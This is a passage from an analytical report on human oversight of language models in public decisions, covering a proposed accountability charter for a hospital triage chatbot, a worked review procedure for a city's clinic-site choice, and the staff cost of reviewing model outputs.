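Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, make a similar demand for clinical use. They argue that a hospital should not give a language model any influence over care just because it writes well or scores well on tests. The hospital has to meet three conditions first:

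- It has evidence in proportion to the clinical risk, from the setting where it will use the model.
- Clinicians have the time, authority and support to question and override the output.
- Vendors, institutions and clinical services have agreed who is responsible for each foreseeable failure.

Strength on one condition cannot make up for weakness on another, so each condition works like a veto in a decision table. By this standard, few uses so far qualify for delegation. A cited systematic review found 4,609 clinical studies of language models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomized trials.

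The hospital would record its commitments in a charter. Mourão and Juliasse write one for an imaginary triage chatbot. Before launch, the chatbot runs in the background on local patients, and staff measure how often it underestimates a case's urgency. After launch, a clinician confirms every decision about urgency. A senior doctor owns the charter, the hospital logs every input, output and override, and any change to the model requires new validation.

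The proposal's best method for finding omissions is to measure errors on real patients. If the chatbot never asks about an important symptom, some patients will turn out to be sicker than it indicated, even if nobody had put that symptom on a checklist. This works only for decisions that a hospital makes often and whose results it learns soon. It would not work for a city choosing a clinic site, because the city makes that choice once and the flood that would reveal a mistake may not come for 30 years.

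The charter also requires monthly checks on the reviewers, including how often they override the model and how long they take. An override rate near zero could mean either that the model is excellent or that clinicians approve everything. Planting a few known errors during a test would help the hospital tell which.

Under one suspension rule, the hospital would stop using the chatbot after two consecutive months above an agreed error rate, or after a single very serious case of underestimated urgency. The first condition is sensible, but the second looks too strict. If a hospital handled 1,000 cases a month and such an error occurred once in 10,000 cases, it would suspend the chatbot about every ten months. Triage nurses make serious mistakes too, so the hospital needs to compare their error rate with the chatbot's before deciding that suspension makes patients safer.

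No hospital has tried the charter. Mourão and Juliasse did not involve patients or frontline staff from poorer countries in its initial development, and they have not estimated its cost.

### A review procedure for the clinic site

Probably none of these laws would apply to the city's choice between two clinic sites. The software is not medical, the decision is not about a particular person, the city is not a federal agency, and choosing sites for buildings is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The city would have to adopt safeguards voluntarily, and it could combine six from the sources already described.

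| Step | Where it comes from | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| List decision points before seeing the output | MCI's workflow, Bond and colleagues | Experiments support prompting people with categories; the full step is only a proposal |
| Mark each point as covered or not | Joren and colleagues, Mohammadi, FDA | Tested on questions with known answers; FDA only recommends showing missing inputs |
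| Require abstention on uncovered points | Mohammadi, Kirichenko and colleagues | Tested; works poorly when the material is misleading |
| Set a threshold for escalation | Kalai and colleagues, Boresta and colleagues | Confidence thresholds tested on question sets; the weight audit tried on simulated stakeholders |
| Have a qualified person decide | European Commission, Government Analysis Function | A future legal duty for high-risk systems; trials of reviewers had mixed results |
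| Log and sample results | European Commission, Mourão and Juliasse, Home Office | The Home Office samples summaries; the fuller version is only a proposal |

Nobody has tested the six steps together.

The city starts by asking a planner, a nurse manager and a drainage engineer to write separate lists of what the choice depends on. Each gets category names such as access, hazards and legal limits, and a warning that people usually miss important points. The model also writes a list and is not restricted to the documents. An analyst then merges the four lists, and the merged list includes flood risk because the engineer thought of it. If all four sources miss a point, the later steps will not recover it.

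The analyst then checks each point against the reference material and the model's comparison.

| Decision point | Covered by the material? | Covered by the model's comparison? | What the city does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes, land prices | Yes | Checks the figures |
| Travel time | Yes, bus timetables | Yes | Checks the figures |
| Staffing | Yes, staffing survey | Yes | Checks the figures |
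| Wheelchair access | Yes, planning file | No | Asks the model to add it |
| Flood risk | No, the file only mentions a river | No | Adds a row and leaves the scores blank |

The model can fill the gap on wheelchair access from the planning file, but it should abstain on flood risk until someone finds a map. If wheelchair access is equally good at both sites, the city can leave it out of the weighted sum.

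Escalation means sending a point to a person with the right expertise. Every blank is escalated automatically. For the other scores, the city could use the threshold formula to accept only those with at least a 99% chance of being right, but it has no reliable estimate of that chance. A more practical rule is to escalate any score that could plausibly change the winner.

With flood risk weighted at 0.20, site A's lead over site B is:

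0.8 × 0.30 + 0.20 × (A's flood score − B's flood score)

Site B therefore wins if its flood score is more than 1.2 points higher than A's. An office worker cannot judge that from a note about a river, so the city sends the engineer to both sites.

Without seeing any suggestion from the model, the engineer scores A at 2 and B at 8, which puts B ahead by 0.96. The same rule then shows which other scores need checking. Correcting any one of site A's scores on cost, travel time or staffing would not put it ahead, even if the correct score were 10. Site B would lose only if its score were too high by more than 3.0 points on cost, 3.4 on travel time or 4.8 on staffing. The city can check quickly for errors of that size and stop there, unless several scores look doubtful.

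An official makes the decision and can reject the recommendation, ask for more work or choose neither site. The official also sets the flood weight, because it is a value judgement, not something the engineer can measure. The city might prefer to set a minimum flood score, which would rule out site A whatever its price.

Finally, the city saves the lists, the documents, the name and version of the model, its output and the reasons for each change. The AI Act's six-month minimum would be far too short, because a flood or an appeal could come years later. The city can learn little from a single clinic about how well the procedure works, so it would need to sample many decisions made with a model and give each to someone who writes a new list of decision points without seeing the old one.

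If reviewers find no serious errors in n randomly chosen decisions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 60 decisions, that is 5%. This calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error in the sample. If they miss some, the true rate could be higher.

### The cost of reviewing

The full procedure might take the clinic a few days of staff time, which is little compared with the cost of building on a flood plain. The objection that human review does not scale is much stronger for an office with thousands of cases.

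The Department of Veterans Affairs did not need to read all 76,000 contracts with equal care. Reading each one for just 15 minutes would take 19,000 hours, or a month of full-time work for about 119 people. Giving each of the roughly 2,000 flagged contracts a full hour would take 2,000 hours, or a month's work for about 13 people, which is feasible for an organisation with nearly 500,000 employees.

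Wrongly cancelling a contract could stop the maintenance of a patient lift, while wrongly keeping one mostly wastes money until somebody notices. A person should therefore review every cancellation the tool proposes, as well as a random sample of the other contracts to estimate how much waste the tool misses.

Asylum decisions have no such safe default, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger. Checking only a sample of summaries is therefore not enough. Review also reduces the time the tool saves. The Home Office pilot saved 23 minutes per transcript, so a check that took longer than that would cancel the saving.

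Sending only low-confidence answers to people reduces the reviewers' work, but it misses the model's confident errors. These are common enough that an office should also check a random share of the answers it would otherwise accept. The size of that share depends on the harm from each error as well as the reviewers' budget.

Listing decision points is easier to scale, because an office can write one list for each type of decision and reuse it. However, staff may stop considering anything that isn't on the list. Also asking what is unusual about the current case takes a few minutes and might reveal something the list omits, such as a river near a proposed clinic when no earlier clinic was near one.

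For organisations that lack the resources to adopt the whole charter, Mourão and Juliasse suggest starting with three written items: what the model may and may not do, its level of risk, and who is responsible. They say this prevents use beyond the approved purpose, which they consider the most common failure. That seems optimistic, since a busy clinician could still ask a chatbot something else. Their suggestion that regional or national bodies share templates and pool audits is more promising, because a small clinic could then use an experienced auditor for a few days a year.
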